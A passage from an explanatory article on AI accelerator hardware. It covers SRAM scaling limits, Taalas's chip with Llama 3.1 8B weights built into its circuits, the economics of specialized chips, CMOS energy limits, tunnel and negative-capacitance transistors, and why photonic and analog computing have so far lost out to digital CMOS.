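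Cerebras and Groq have nonetheless found buyers. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and took over much of its design team. That same month, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras by 2028.

### On-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

Chips like these gain little from new process nodes. The first Cerebras wafer, made at 16 nm, had 18 gigabytes of memory. The second, at 7 nm, had 40. The third, at 5 nm, has 44, which is 10% more than the second, while its number of logic transistors rose by about 50%. Half of the wafer is already memory, so Cerebras can add more memory only by removing arithmetic units. Its next system will use the same 5 nm wafer with more power.

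An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors, and designers have long built it from the smallest transistors a process offers. Much of the recent gain in logic density came from rearranging circuits, for example by giving each transistor fewer fins. A memory cell that already has one fin per transistor can't use fewer. The transistors in a cell also have to match closely or the cell loses its data, and matching gets harder as they shrink.

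Xie and colleagues write that the SRAM cell in TSMC's standard 3 nm process is no smaller than at 5 nm, and that the same holds for 2 nm and beyond. The claim about 2 nm is probably too strong, since TSMC has presented a 2 nm cell about a sixth smaller, though that is still a small gain for two generations. Groq's chips could gain memory another way, because Nvidia plans to stack extra memory dies on top of a later version. Whole-wafer chips do not yet have that option.

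### A chip that holds one model

Taalas, a company founded in Toronto in 2023, avoids reading weights from memory by building them into the chip's circuits. Its first chip, the HC1, announced in February 2026, contains the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. TSMC makes the 815 mm² chip, which has 53 billion transistors, on a 6 nm process.

The weights sit in mask ROM, memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes in the chip's wiring. Ljubisa Bajic, the company's chief executive, told The Next Platform (2026) that a single transistor stores four bits and also does the associated multiplication. He would not explain how, beyond saying that the method is fully digital.

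Holding a 4-bit weight in SRAM takes 24 transistors, so 8 billion weights would need 192 billion, more than three times as many as the HC1 has. The HC1 uses one transistor per weight, so the weights take up about 15% of its transistors and leave the rest for adding up the products and storing conversations.

Taalas says the HC1 generates more than 17,000 tokens per second for one user, about 74 times the H200's baseline and nine times Cerebras's speed. In tests of the company's public chatbot, heise online measured almost 16,000 tokens per second, and the electronics site CNX Software reports 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions.

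The comparison favors the HC1 in two ways. It measures speed for a single user, where GPUs do worst because they are meant to serve hundreds of people at once. The HC1 also uses less precise weights, a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Taalas acknowledges that this makes its answers somewhat worse than a GPU's. The company plans to use a standard 4-bit format in its second generation. Taalas is also the only source for the claims that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much as GPUs and uses a tenth of the power.

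The HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B. Customers can change how much text the model considers and fine-tune it with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the fixed ones. Llama 3.1 was already a year and a half old when the chip appeared, and Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, guessed that Taalas needs a long lead time for each new model.

Model size is the other problem. Bajic said a model with trillions of weights would need only a few tens of chips. Two trillion weights on 50 chips would be 40 billion per chip, five times as many as the HC1 holds, so his estimate depends on future chips being much denser.

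AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to acquire Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, but did not name a price. According to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, AMD completed the purchase on 17 November. The article cites AMD's quarterly report for a price of about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional. AMD plans to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its GPUs, so customers would still have programmable chips for other work.

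### Design cost and obsolescence

A specialized chip has to earn back its design cost before the work it was designed for changes. According to the published summary of Dally's talk, designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that costs $900 million, or $900 per chip if the company sells a million, a volume few specialized chips reach.

Taalas spent much less. Its 24 people produced the HC1 in about two and a half years for $30 million, roughly 60 person-years. Suppose a company spends G dollars a year to serve one model on GPUs, and a hardwired chip really does the same work for a twentieth of the cost. If the model stays in use for T years, the chip pays for itself when

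G × (1 − 1/20) × T > $30 million

If T is one year, the company has to spend about $32 million a year on that model for the chip to pay for itself. If a better model replaces it after six months, the figure doubles to $63 million. The largest AI services spend far more than this, so on these assumptions the chip would pay for itself, but they also replace their models most often.

Later chips should be cheaper than the first because Taalas would keep the design and change only the weights. Channel Insider's *AMD to Acquire Taalas, Expand AI Inference Roadmap* (2026) reports the company's estimate that going from design to finished silicon takes two months, because only a few of the chip's layers change. Taalas has not yet shown this with a frontier model.

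Dally has argued against this kind of chip on different grounds. Every designer has to specialize somewhat by choosing how much memory bandwidth and arithmetic a chip has, and any program that needs a different ratio will leave part of the chip idle. He accepts this idle hardware because the choice is unavoidable, but he objects to restrictions that save nothing, such as limiting a chip to multiplying matrices of one size or fixing one method of attention (the step in which a language model relates words to one another) in its circuits.

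This is a good argument against hardwiring the method, since a GPU's matrix instructions have already removed most of the overhead. It is a weaker argument against hardwiring the weights, which removes the need to read them from memory, the largest remaining overhead in generating text for one user.

### A threshold for specialization

Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, argues that specialization stops paying altogether once enough of the work keeps changing. Lu divides the work into two parts. In the scalable part, a share S, more computation keeps improving the result, so developers keep changing the software and need programmable hardware. The remaining share, 1 − S, is bounded, meaning that more computation would not improve the result. A specialized circuit does the bounded work R times as efficiently as programmable hardware. If a designer gives it a fraction x of the chip, the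 running time is

T(x) = (1 − S)/(1 + (R − 1)x) + S/(1 − x)

During the bounded work the whole chip is busy, and the specialized fraction x runs R times as fast as the rest. During the scalable work only the programmable part, 1 − x, can help. Adding specialized hardware therefore speeds up the bounded work and slows down the scalable work. When S is at least 1 − 1/R, the slowdown outweighs the speedup for any amount of specialized hardware, so the best choice is to build none.

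For R = 10 the threshold is S = 0.9. Here is how the gain shrinks on the way there:

| Scalable share, S | Best specialized fraction of the chip | Speedup of the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 1.25 times |
| 0.8 | 5% | 1.02 times |
| 0.9 | 0 | none |

Lu's examples come mostly from graphics, where GPU makers replaced fixed lighting and texture circuits with programmable ones and neural networks now do much of the work of finishing an image. Lu counts matrix units as programmable hardware because almost every current AI method needs them. So the threshold applies only to narrower hardware, such as the HC1, and not to the TPU or Nvidia's matrix instructions.

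The threshold assumes that the specialized circuit sits idle whenever the scalable work runs, which is often untrue in a data centre. With many users, specialized chips can serve some requests while GPUs serve others, so both stay busy. The gain in throughput for the same hardware budget is then 1/(S + (1 − S)/R), which is above 1 for any R above 1. With S = 0.9 and R = 10 it is 1.10, where Lu's formula gives no gain. If the scarce resource is power and not area, idle circuits use little of it, which was the original argument for filling dark silicon with accelerators.

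Specialization still yields little when only a small share of the work can move off GPUs. If nine-tenths of it had to stay there, even an infinitely efficient chip would improve overall efficiency by only 11%. The share that can move depends on whether users are content with a fixed model, and nobody has a good way to measure this in advance.

Neither formula includes the cost of design, which may be falling. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had AI coding agents write a separate solver for each of 189 families of SAT problems, logic puzzles that engineers use to check circuits and software. The agent received 80% of the examples in a family, wrote a solver from scratch and improved it over repeated trials. The researchers then tested it on the other 20%. A solver cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half to produce. On average, the specialized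 solvers were five times as fast as the best of four competition-winning general ones, including the time to check their answers.

This evidence is about software. Green and colleagues say that making a new chip is extremely expensive, and they limit their claim to tasks with varied inputs, measurable performance and answers that a machine can check. Parts of chip design fit that description, because engineers can simulate a circuit's speed and verify that it multiplies correctly. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* goes further, claiming that AI design tools are sharply reducing the cost of starting a chip.

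Dally is more cautious and expects AI agents to take entry-level programming jobs but not hardware design. He also says the specialized core is the easy part. One of his students' chips was built to compare gene sequences, and an engineer could describe its core circuit in an afternoon. The hard work was the memory system and the network around it. His long-term plan is a GPU that supplies the memory system and network and has blocks that a compiler can configure for each program. Even if design became cheaper, chipmakers would still have to pay for masks and wait months for a foundry to make the wafers.

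### The energy limit of CMOS

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how little energy an operation could use in principle. They added up the minimum energy for switching transistors, charging wires and leakage, starting from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit takes at least kT × ln 2, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit floating-point numbers. That is about 0.2 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per operation, or some 70,000 times the Landauer minimum for a single bit.

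"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" (2023) estimated a limit of about 4,700 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. Nvidia's rated speeds suggest more room. An H100 has no 4-bit units, so it performs 4-bit arithmetic at its 8-bit speed, about 2.9 trillion operations per joule without sparsity, which is 1,600 times below the limit. A B200 performs about 9 trillion, 520 times below it. A processor only 200 times below the limit would perform 24 trillion, more than a B200 achieves, so the 2023 comparison must have counted each operation in a larger format as several 4-bit operations.

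| | Trillions of 4-bit operations per joule | Distance from the limit | In doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 2.9 | 1,600 times | 10.7 |
| B200 (2024) | 9 | 520 times | 9.0 |
| Magnet prototype, counting skipped zeros | 100 | 47 times | 5.6 |

Nvidia used up 1.7 of those doublings between the H100 and the B200, but about one of them came from adding 4-bit units. In a fixed 16-bit format, operations per joule rose only about 1.5 times. Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. At an assumed 2 kilowatts, it would perform about 17 trillion per joule, which is one more doubling.

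The limit is for 4-bit numbers, so smaller formats could exceed it. The remaining improvement of several hundred times has to come from lower-energy switching and shorter wires. If efficiency kept growing at 34% a year, the rate for recent AI supercomputers, chips would go from the B200's efficiency to the limit in about 21 years. TSMC plans slower progress. It hopes to make logic 2.3 times as efficient between its 3 nm process and the one due in 2029, which would provide 1.2 of the nine doublings needed.

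## Whether the power limit improved the chances of non-CMOS computing

The power limit created three possible openings for other technologies. A new device could replace the silicon transistor in otherwise ordinary digital chips. A new kind of computer could come into use as a separate accelerator, as GPUs did. Or a new technology could supply a part, such as a memory or a communication link, for systems that still compute in CMOS.

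### A transistor that works at a lower voltage

A better switch would bring the largest gain, because it would save energy in every part of a chip that charges and discharges. Lowering the supply from 0.7 volts to 0.3 would cut switching energy by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4, in the arithmetic units, the on-chip memory and the wires between them. Intel's Natarajan sets the same target in *Intel Foundry is Paving the Way Towards the Trillion Transistor Chip*, writing that radically better energy efficiency will require new transistors that perform well at supplies below 0.3 volts.

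Thomas Theis and Paul Solomon of IBM argued for a new kind of transistor in *Science* in 2010. According to Physics Today's summary, *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010), they attributed the plateau in clock speeds to supply voltages that had stuck at about 1 volt. They thought the only decisive solution was to change the physics of the transistor so that it could run at a lower voltage.

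Solomon (2010), in *Device Proposals beyond Silicon CMOS*, gives the numbers behind this argument. At the 22 nm node, switching the smallest transistor on its own takes about 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Switching it together with its wires takes about 10⁻¹⁶, a hundred times as much, and the capacitance of a millimetre of wire barely changes from one generation to the next. A new device that used no energy internally but drove its wires at the old voltage would therefore save only about 1%. To save more, the voltage has to fall, and an ordinary transistor needs at least

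V = (kT/q) × ln(r)

to change its current by a factor of r. For r = 100,000, that is 0.3 volts at room temperature, before adding the extra voltage that makes the transistor fast.

The industry had changed its switch before. *Device and Architecture Outlook for Beyond CMOS Switches* recounts that bipolar transistors, the first type, arrived when vacuum tubes were reaching similar power limits. Field-effect transistors replaced bipolar ones in most uses in the late 1980s for the same reason. Solomon and Theis (2010), in *In Quest of the 'Next Switch'*, therefore treated lower power as a key requirement for any successor. By 2017 Theis saw hope in more than new devices. The IEEE Computer Society's summary of his article with Philip Wong also lists new architectures and new ways of integrating chips.

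A switch can get past 60 millivolts in two ways, because the subthreshold swing is the product of two factors. Awale, Klymenko and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-Thermionic Switching in a Negative-Capacitance Bandgap-Change Field-Effect Transistor*, write it as

swing = (1 + C_s/C_ins) × ln(10) × kT/q

C_ins is the capacitance of the gate insulator, and C_s is that of the silicon under it. The factor in brackets, 1 + C_s/C_ins, is how many millivolts the gate voltage must change to move the barrier by one millivolt. In an ordinary transistor it is never below 1. The other factor, 60 millivolts, is thermal. Tunnel transistors avoid the thermal factor, and negative-capacitance transistors reduce the one in brackets.

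### Tunnel transistors

In an ordinary transistor, a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to leak across the barrier. A tunnel transistor has a p-type source and draws its electrons from the valence band, the range of energies that electrons bound to atoms can have. No electron can have an energy in the gap just above that band, so the source lacks the energetic electrons that would leak.

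The gate turns the transistor on by pulling the channel's conduction band, where electrons move freely, below the top of the source's valence band. Electrons can then tunnel through the thin barrier between the source and the channel. When the gate pushes the conduction band back up, the electrons have no states to tunnel into, and the current stops abruptly.

In simulations that include crystal vibrations or short channels, the swing is typically 20 to 30 millivolts. Measurements collected in the IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) show that a few tunnel transistors have come close to that range, but only at tiny currents. The table gives currents per micrometre of transistor width.

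| Tunnel transistor | Swing (millivolts) | Current at that swing |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon and indium arsenide | about 20 | 0.1 picoamperes |
| Indium phosphide and gallium arsenide | 30 | 1 picoampere |
| Nanowire of three antimony and arsenic compounds | 48 | 67 nanoamperes |
| The same nanowire, at the 60 millivolt limit | 60 | 310 nanoamperes |
| Needed even for low-power circuits | below 60 | 1,000 to 10,000 nanoamperes |

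Low current makes a switch slow because the transistor has to charge the next capacitor. Suppose the load is 1 femtofarad and the supply is 0.3 volts, so each switch moves 0.3 femtocoulombs. At 100 microamperes this takes 3 picoseconds. At 310 nanoamperes it takes about a nanosecond, which is a full clock cycle at 1 gigahertz, and a cycle has to fit perhaps 20 switches in sequence. At 0.1 picoamperes it takes 3 milliseconds. The nanowire can carry more than 310 nanoamperes, but above that its current rises no more steeply than an ordinary transistor's.

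Raising the current is hard because tunnelling becomes exponentially less likely as the gap widens and as the electrons' effective mass grows. Materials with a small gap and light electrons pass more current when on, but in practice they have also leaked more when off. Defects add to the difficulty by blurring the band edges. Optical measurements show that the band edge of pure gallium arsenide is sharp enough for a swing of 17 millivolts, but electrical measurements on real diodes generally give more than 90. *Dual-Material Double-Gate Source-Pocket Tunnel Field Effect Transistor with Homogeneous Gate Dielectric* (2025), a simulation study, still cites low current as the reason tunnel transistors do not suit high-performance circuits.

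### Negative capacitance

Salahuddin and Datta (2007), in *Use of negative capacitance to provide a sub-threshold slope*, proposed changing only the gate insulator by adding a ferroelectric, a material that holds an electric polarization and can flip it. Over part of its range, positive feedback inside the material makes the voltage across it fall as its charge rises, so it acts as a capacitor with negative capacitance. At room temperature, the swing is 60 × (1 + C_s/C_ins) millivolts per tenfold change in current, where C_s is the capacitance of the semiconductor and C_ins that of the insulator. If C_ins is −2 × C_s, the part in brackets is 0.5 and the swing is 30 millivolts.

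The electrons still cross an ordinary barrier, so the current can stay as high as in today's chips. This makes the idea much easier to adopt than tunnelling. Manufacturers already use hafnium oxide as an insulator, and adding zirconium makes it ferroelectric. GlobalFoundries tried this in its 14 nm process and, according to the IEEE roadmap, got a better swing, less leakage, lower active power and test circuits that ran at gigahertz speeds.

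But C_s does not stay constant. Awale and colleagues cite an analysis by Cao and Banerjee, who found that the channel's capacitance rises rapidly near the threshold. Suppose C_s is 0.1 when the transistor is off and 1 near the threshold. With C_ins at −0.2, the swing is 30 millivolts at first, but near the threshold the part in brackets becomes negative. The transistor then becomes unstable, and the voltage at which it switches depends on its previous state. Avoiding this takes a C_ins of about −1.1, which raises the swing to 55 millivolts when the transistor is off and removes most of the benefit.

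Experiments have not settled whether transistors can exhibit negative capacitance. *A Critical Review of Recent Progress on Negative Capacitance Field-Effect Transistors* (2019) describes widely scattered data and raises the question of whether any device had unambiguously shown the effect.

Awale and colleagues propose instead using the ferroelectric to amplify the electric field in a channel made of two stacked layers of graphene. The field opens a gap that blocks the current. In their simulation, the swing is 15 millivolts at room temperature. But the on current is only about 100 times the off current, because graphene's largest possible gap is small. At the simulated currents, a billion such transistors, each a tenth of a micrometre wide, would leak roughly 600 amperes. Cooling the device to 100 kelvin raises the ratio to 390,000. The group expects materials with larger gaps to raise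 the ratio similarly at room temperature, but has not simulated them yet.

### Relays, cooling and the state of the search

Tiny mechanical relays have almost no swing and no leakage because an air gap separates the contacts. Simulations in the IEEE roadmap suggest that relay circuits could use less than a tenth of the energy of transistor circuits. But relays are slow because a part has to move, and their contacts wear. Relays with tungsten contacts have lasted a billion cycles in tests, and the roadmap projects 10¹⁶ cycles below 1 volt. At 1 gigahertz, a relay that switches on one clock tick in ten would complete a billion cycles in ten seconds and 10¹⁶ in about three years.

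Cooling lowers the limit, since the minimum swing is proportional to temperature. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, it is about 15 millivolts. But an ideal refrigerator in a 300-kelvin room needs (300 − 77)/77, or 2.9, joules to remove each joule of heat, so the total energy is 3.9 times what the chip uses. The supply voltage would have to fall by half to offset this, and further with a real refrigerator, which is less efficient.

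*2D Canonical Approach for Beating the Boltzmann Tyranny Using Memory* (2025) lists several other candidates, including transistors whose source supplies fewer energetic electrons. Solomon observed in 2010 that proposals seemed less viable the more they differed from CMOS. Devices that switch using electron spin, for example, have to convert a voltage into spin and back, and it has been hard to get enough gain to make up for the losses.

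None of these switches is on the industry's main path in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Imec's roadmap to 2038 has the industry moving from nanosheets to complementary transistors, which stack the n-type device on the p-type one. Natarajan says only that tunnel, ferroelectric and negative-capacitance transistors "merit exploration".

Ordinary transistors have also improved at low voltage, which reduces the energy that a replacement could save. Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* reports that processor cores with Intel's gate-all-around transistors and backside power ran about 30% faster near 0.5 volts than cores with FinFETs. If CMOS chips settle at 0.5 volts, a 0.3-volt switch would cut switching energy by a factor of 2.8 instead of 5.4.

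CMOS took about 25 years to go from invention to dominance, so the wait for tunnel transistors, which date from 1992, is not yet extraordinarily long. But CMOS had a market in digital watches while it improved, and tunnel transistors and other steep-slope devices have not found a comparable one.

### Why the odds for a separate accelerator looked better

A company that develops a new kind of computer has to beat the CMOS chips that will be on sale when it finishes. While Dennard scaling lasted, the energy per switching event fell about 2.7-fold every generation, or roughly every two years. The table shows how much CMOS would improve during a five-year project at that rate, at the recent rate for AI hardware, and at the rate from new process nodes alone, assuming that a new node cuts power by 25 to 30% every three years.

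| Source of improvement | Efficiency gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dennard scaling | 64% | 12 times |
| Recent AI hardware | 34 to 40% | 4.3 to 5.4 times |
| New process nodes alone | 10 to 13% | 1.6 to 1.8 times |

A rival to ordinary processors therefore competes with chips that improve much more slowly than they did in 1995. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025), a history of designing hardware and software together, gives dataflow computers as an example from the earlier period. These computers, which ran each operation as soon as its inputs were ready, never sold widely, probably in part because the growing supply of transistors let simpler designs improve without new software. Once improvement in general-purpose chips slowed, engineers had more reason to try something different. Anton, a machine built in 2008 for scientific simulations, was 500 times as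 fast as the commodity hardware of its day.

Unusual chips also became easier to program. Google developed its TPU together with TensorFlow, a programming framework for neural networks. In such a framework, a developer asks for a matrix multiplication and the software sends it to whatever chip is available. A photonic or analog chip could do the multiplication without the developer rewriting the network.

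Neural networks also tolerate errors, which suits machines that represent numbers by the strength of a light beam or a current. Such a machine has to tell neighbouring levels apart despite noise, and a 16-bit number needs 65,536 levels, while a 4-bit number needs only 16. Before neural networks, few important programs could have used a computer that imprecise.

### Why specialized CMOS took most of the opening

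CMOS accelerators benefited from the same changes and did not need new factories. Nvidia and Google could order chips from the foundries that already made processors, and their products avoided the slowdown that should have helped newcomers. As the table shows, specialization kept AI hardware improving about three times as fast per year as new process nodes alone would have allowed.

Low precision helped CMOS at least as much as its rivals. The move from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers made analog computing accurate enough for useful work, but it also cut the energy needed for a digital multiplication by a factor of about 18.

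This leaves little arithmetic energy for a rival to save. Suppose arithmetic takes a share a of a chip's energy, and a new technology makes it free but adds conversion energy equal to a share c of the old total. The chip then does

gain = 1 / (1 − a + c)

times as much work per joule. If arithmetic takes half the energy and conversion costs nothing, the gain is 2. If conversion takes a tenth of the old energy, it falls to 1.7. The next table gives the limit for free conversion, along with the time that AI hardware takes to make the same gain at 34 to 40% a year.

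| Arithmetic's share of energy | Largest possible gain | Time for AI hardware to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | about 9 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.1 to 2.4 years |
| 80% | 5 times | 4.8 to 5.5 years |

Arithmetic probably accounts for less than half of a GPU's energy use. Nvidia's Magnet prototype performs about five and a half times as many operations per joule as a B200. If the B200's arithmetic were as efficient as Magnet, it would use 18% of the GPU's energy, and the rest would be used for memory, communication and control. The share could be higher, since the prototype's figure may reflect favourable conditions.

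The limit applies to technologies that only reduce the energy used for arithmetic. Some analog and photonic designs also keep the weights in place, which saves the energy needed to fetch them, but CMOS designs can do this too. Taalas fixes the weights in its circuits, and IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip that keeps its memory next to its arithmetic, reaches up to five times the energy efficiency of an H100 on vision programs, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

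### The cost of converting to light and back

A photonic chip receives its inputs as digital numbers in electronic form. A digital-to-analog converter turns each number into a voltage, and a modulator uses the voltage to set the strength of a light beam. After the light passes through the array, a detector and an analog-to-digital converter turn it back into a number. Analog electronic chips don't use light but still need the converters.

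The case for paying this cost is that one conversion can serve many multiplications. An array with N rows and N columns takes in N numbers and puts out N for each input vector, which makes 2N conversions for N² multiplications. Loading the weights takes another N² conversions, but the chip can reuse them for B input vectors before it needs new ones. The number of conversions per multiplication is then

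2/N + 1/B

With N = 64 and B = 1,000, this comes to 0.03. At an assumed 1 picojoule per conversion, each multiplication uses 0.03 picojoules for conversion, well below the 0.2 picojoules that an 8-bit digital multiplication uses at 45 nm. This is the strongest argument for photonic hardware. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), which describes a photonic system for computer vision, makes this argument when it claims that optical multiplications need "negligible incremental energy". The advantage should grow with the size of the array.

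If the weights change with every input, B is 1, and the energy per multiplication rises to about 1 picojoule, five times that of the digital circuit. This happens in attention, where a language model multiplies two matrices that both depend on the user's text. Large models have a milder version of the problem because their weights do not fit on one array, so the chip has to keep loading new ones.

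Photonics researchers reach much the same conclusion. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) models complete systems and finds that converters and modulators use most of the energy unless the design spreads that energy over a large amount of computation. An earlier study of transformers, the networks behind language models, found that optical hardware saves energy mainly with large models and large batches. However, large batches delay each user's answers.

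### What buyers bought

If the power limit had opened the accelerator market to other technologies, some of them should appear in sales data by now. Epoch AI has sales and price estimates for 24 AI chips, of which seven are from Nvidia, seven from AMD, six from Google, two from Huawei and one each from Amazon and Cambricon. All 24 are digital CMOS chips, as are those it leaves out for lack of data, including chips from Intel, Groq, Cerebras, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* says the logic in the leading American designs comes from TSMC's 3 to 5 nm wafers.

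Spending on these chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. The market for new accelerators was therefore enormous, and CMOS chips supplied it. These data would not include a start-up that sold a few hundred photonic processors, but its market share would be close to zero.

Some unconventional machines are in use, but they are often built in CMOS too. Hala Point, which Sandia National Laboratories received in 2024, imitates 1.15 billion neurons that communicate by brief pulses. It consists of 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are made of ordinary transistors.

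### What photonic systems achieved

Many published comparisons between photonic chips and GPUs are misleading. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) describes a chip that recognizes small images and calculates that it uses 36.5 picojoules per multiply-add, 220 to 330 times less than Nvidia's best GPUs. This figure is based on the summed power of the chip's components and covers only the photonic chip. The lasers, converters and other electronics raise the total from 10.8 to 14.1 watts, or about 48 picojoules per multiply-add.

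The comparison holds only if a GPU uses 8,000 to 12,000 picojoules per multiply-add. At its rated power and speed, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules on 8-bit numbers. The GPU figure probably comes from running a network so small that the GPU sat almost idle. At full load, the GPU would be roughly 50 times as efficient as the photonic chip. Even a GPU that performs one multiply-add per instruction would use less energy than the photonic chip, at 31.5 picojoules by Dally's estimate for the old 45 nm process.

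"Light-Bound Transformers" compares its photonic design with an A100 GPU and an FPGA. On the largest vision network, it lists 13 milliseconds and 2.2 millijoules per image for the photonic design, against 580 milliseconds and 14.5 millijoules for the A100. The A100 figures imply a power draw of 0.025 watts, but the chip is rated at 400 watts. The paper multiplied the GPU's times by ten to allow for overheads, but undoing that would still give only 0.25 watts. The claimed 45-fold speedup and 6.7-fold energy saving are therefore weak evidence of how the design compares with a real A100. The energy saving over the FPGA was only 1.4-fold.

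Better comparisons include the electronics from the start. In *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) estimate the efficiency and density of three photonic designs with their converters included, noting that most earlier work had concentrated on the photonic components. They also combine photonic and electronic processing to make small networks respond faster. This may be a better goal than saving energy, since the limit on savings from energy-free arithmetic does not restrict speed.

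There is less evidence on superconducting computers, and most of it is older. Solomon called one family of superconducting logic the notable exception to the general lack of success among CMOS's rivals. Engineers had built working prototypes that ran extremely fast. The industry dropped the technology from its roadmap in 2007 because no market had appeared, only a few years after CMOS voltage stopped falling. Refrigeration is part of the problem. To keep a chip at 4 kelvin in a 300-kelvin room, an ideal refrigerator uses (300 − 4)/4, or 74, joules for each joule of heat the chip gives off. Counting the chip's own joule, the logic has to be at least 75 times as efficient as CMOS to break even.

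### Dally's view and the hardware lottery

At Dally's 2026 talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, the moderator asked whether emerging technology would play a role. Dally answered that Nvidia always uses the best technology its foundries offer but gets less from new processes and more from architecture. An audience member later asked whether the future could be non-silicon. According to the summary published with the transcript, Dally dismissed such computing as not yet competitive.

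Nvidia earns its money from silicon GPUs, so Dally has a commercial reason to take this view. Intel sells manufacturing, so its commercial interest is the opposite. Natarajan argues that new transistors are necessary because energy efficiency will become the final limit as transistor counts grow. Both could be right, because Dally was speaking about the gains available to a chip designer today and Natarajan about the challenges of the coming decade. Sales figures so far support Dally's view.

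The same audience raised a point less favorable to Nvidia, the "hardware lottery". Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, used the term in a 2020 essay arguing that ideas in AI often win because they suit the available hardware and software. According to Yazdanbakhsh, this speeds progress by concentrating effort on methods that already run well, as happened when deep learning took off on GPUs, but it can also hold back ideas that do not suit them.

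Hooker also argued that specialized hardware makes it more expensive to pursue unconventional ideas. By Dally's estimates, matrix instructions cut the energy of a 16-bit multiply-add 14-fold, but only for algorithms built from large matrix multiplications, so other algorithms use 14 times as much energy for each multiply-add. Developers will rarely accept that to try an algorithm that might better suit a future analog or superconducting machine, and without such algorithms, few customers have a reason to buy the machine.

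The hardware lottery hurts some newcomers less than others. Photonic and analog arrays multiply matrices, the operation the whole field has settled on, so their builders can focus on a single operation. But the arrays are poorly suited to some steps that GPUs handle easily, such as multiplying the changing matrices in attention. Networks designed for photonic hardware would avoid those steps, but someone would have to train them at great expense, probably on GPUs.

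When asked whether there was a way to break the lottery, Dally replied, "Why would we want to?" He had already called it "a very good thing". He may have been half joking, but Nvidia has little reason to want it broken.

### Parts inside CMOS systems

A new technology is much easier to put to use when it does not have to compute. Ferroelectric materials, which researchers hoped would lower the voltage of transistors, already store data in commercial memory chips. Several companies sell or are close to selling memories that record a bit by growing a thin bridge of metal through an insulator. Engineers have built mechanical switches into the wiring layers of a standard 16 nm chip, where the switches hold settings and seldom move, so wear matters less.

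The end of easy scaling helped non-CMOS technologies by making chipmakers more willing to combine materials. Solomon noted in 2010 that three-dimensional stacking and a growing range of materials were making it easier to add a new logic or memory technology to silicon. Joining separate dies in one package has made it easier still, because each die can be made with a different process.

Optical links are the most important case for AI. The energy needed to send a bit over a wire grows with the wire's length, but light loses so little in a fibre that sending a bit a hundred metres takes about as much energy as sending it one. If converting a bit to light and back took 2 picojoules, an optical link would use less energy than an on-chip wire, at 0.1 picojoules per millimetre, for distances over 20 millimetres. Cables between chips use less energy per millimetre than on-chip wires, so an optical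 link has to be longer than that to save energy over a cable. An optical link replaces long electrical connections that already use a lot of energy, whereas a photonic processor has to make up for its conversion energy while competing with a multiplier that uses a fraction of a picojoule.

AI systems now depend on such connections. Dally said that even a trained language model no longer fits on one GPU, and that Nvidia packs 72 GPUs into one cabinet largely to keep the copper cables short. At 200 gigabits per second per cable, the signal fades quickly with distance, which limits how many GPUs can work together as closely as those in one cabinet.

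Lightmatter set out to build photonic processors and now offers an optical link called Passage. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists Passage as an early product with a total capacity of 114 terabits per second, about eight times what one Blackwell GPU exchanges with its neighbours over copper. The survey lists Lightmatter's photonic processors for matrix multiplication as research. Cerebras is considering a wafer of optical links for its processor, and imec expects future AI systems to combine logic, memory, power circuits and optical connections in one package.

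These links leave the computing to CMOS. If they work as planned, GPUs will spend less time waiting for data from other GPUs and do more work with the same transistors, which would raise the performance that a photonic processor has to beat.
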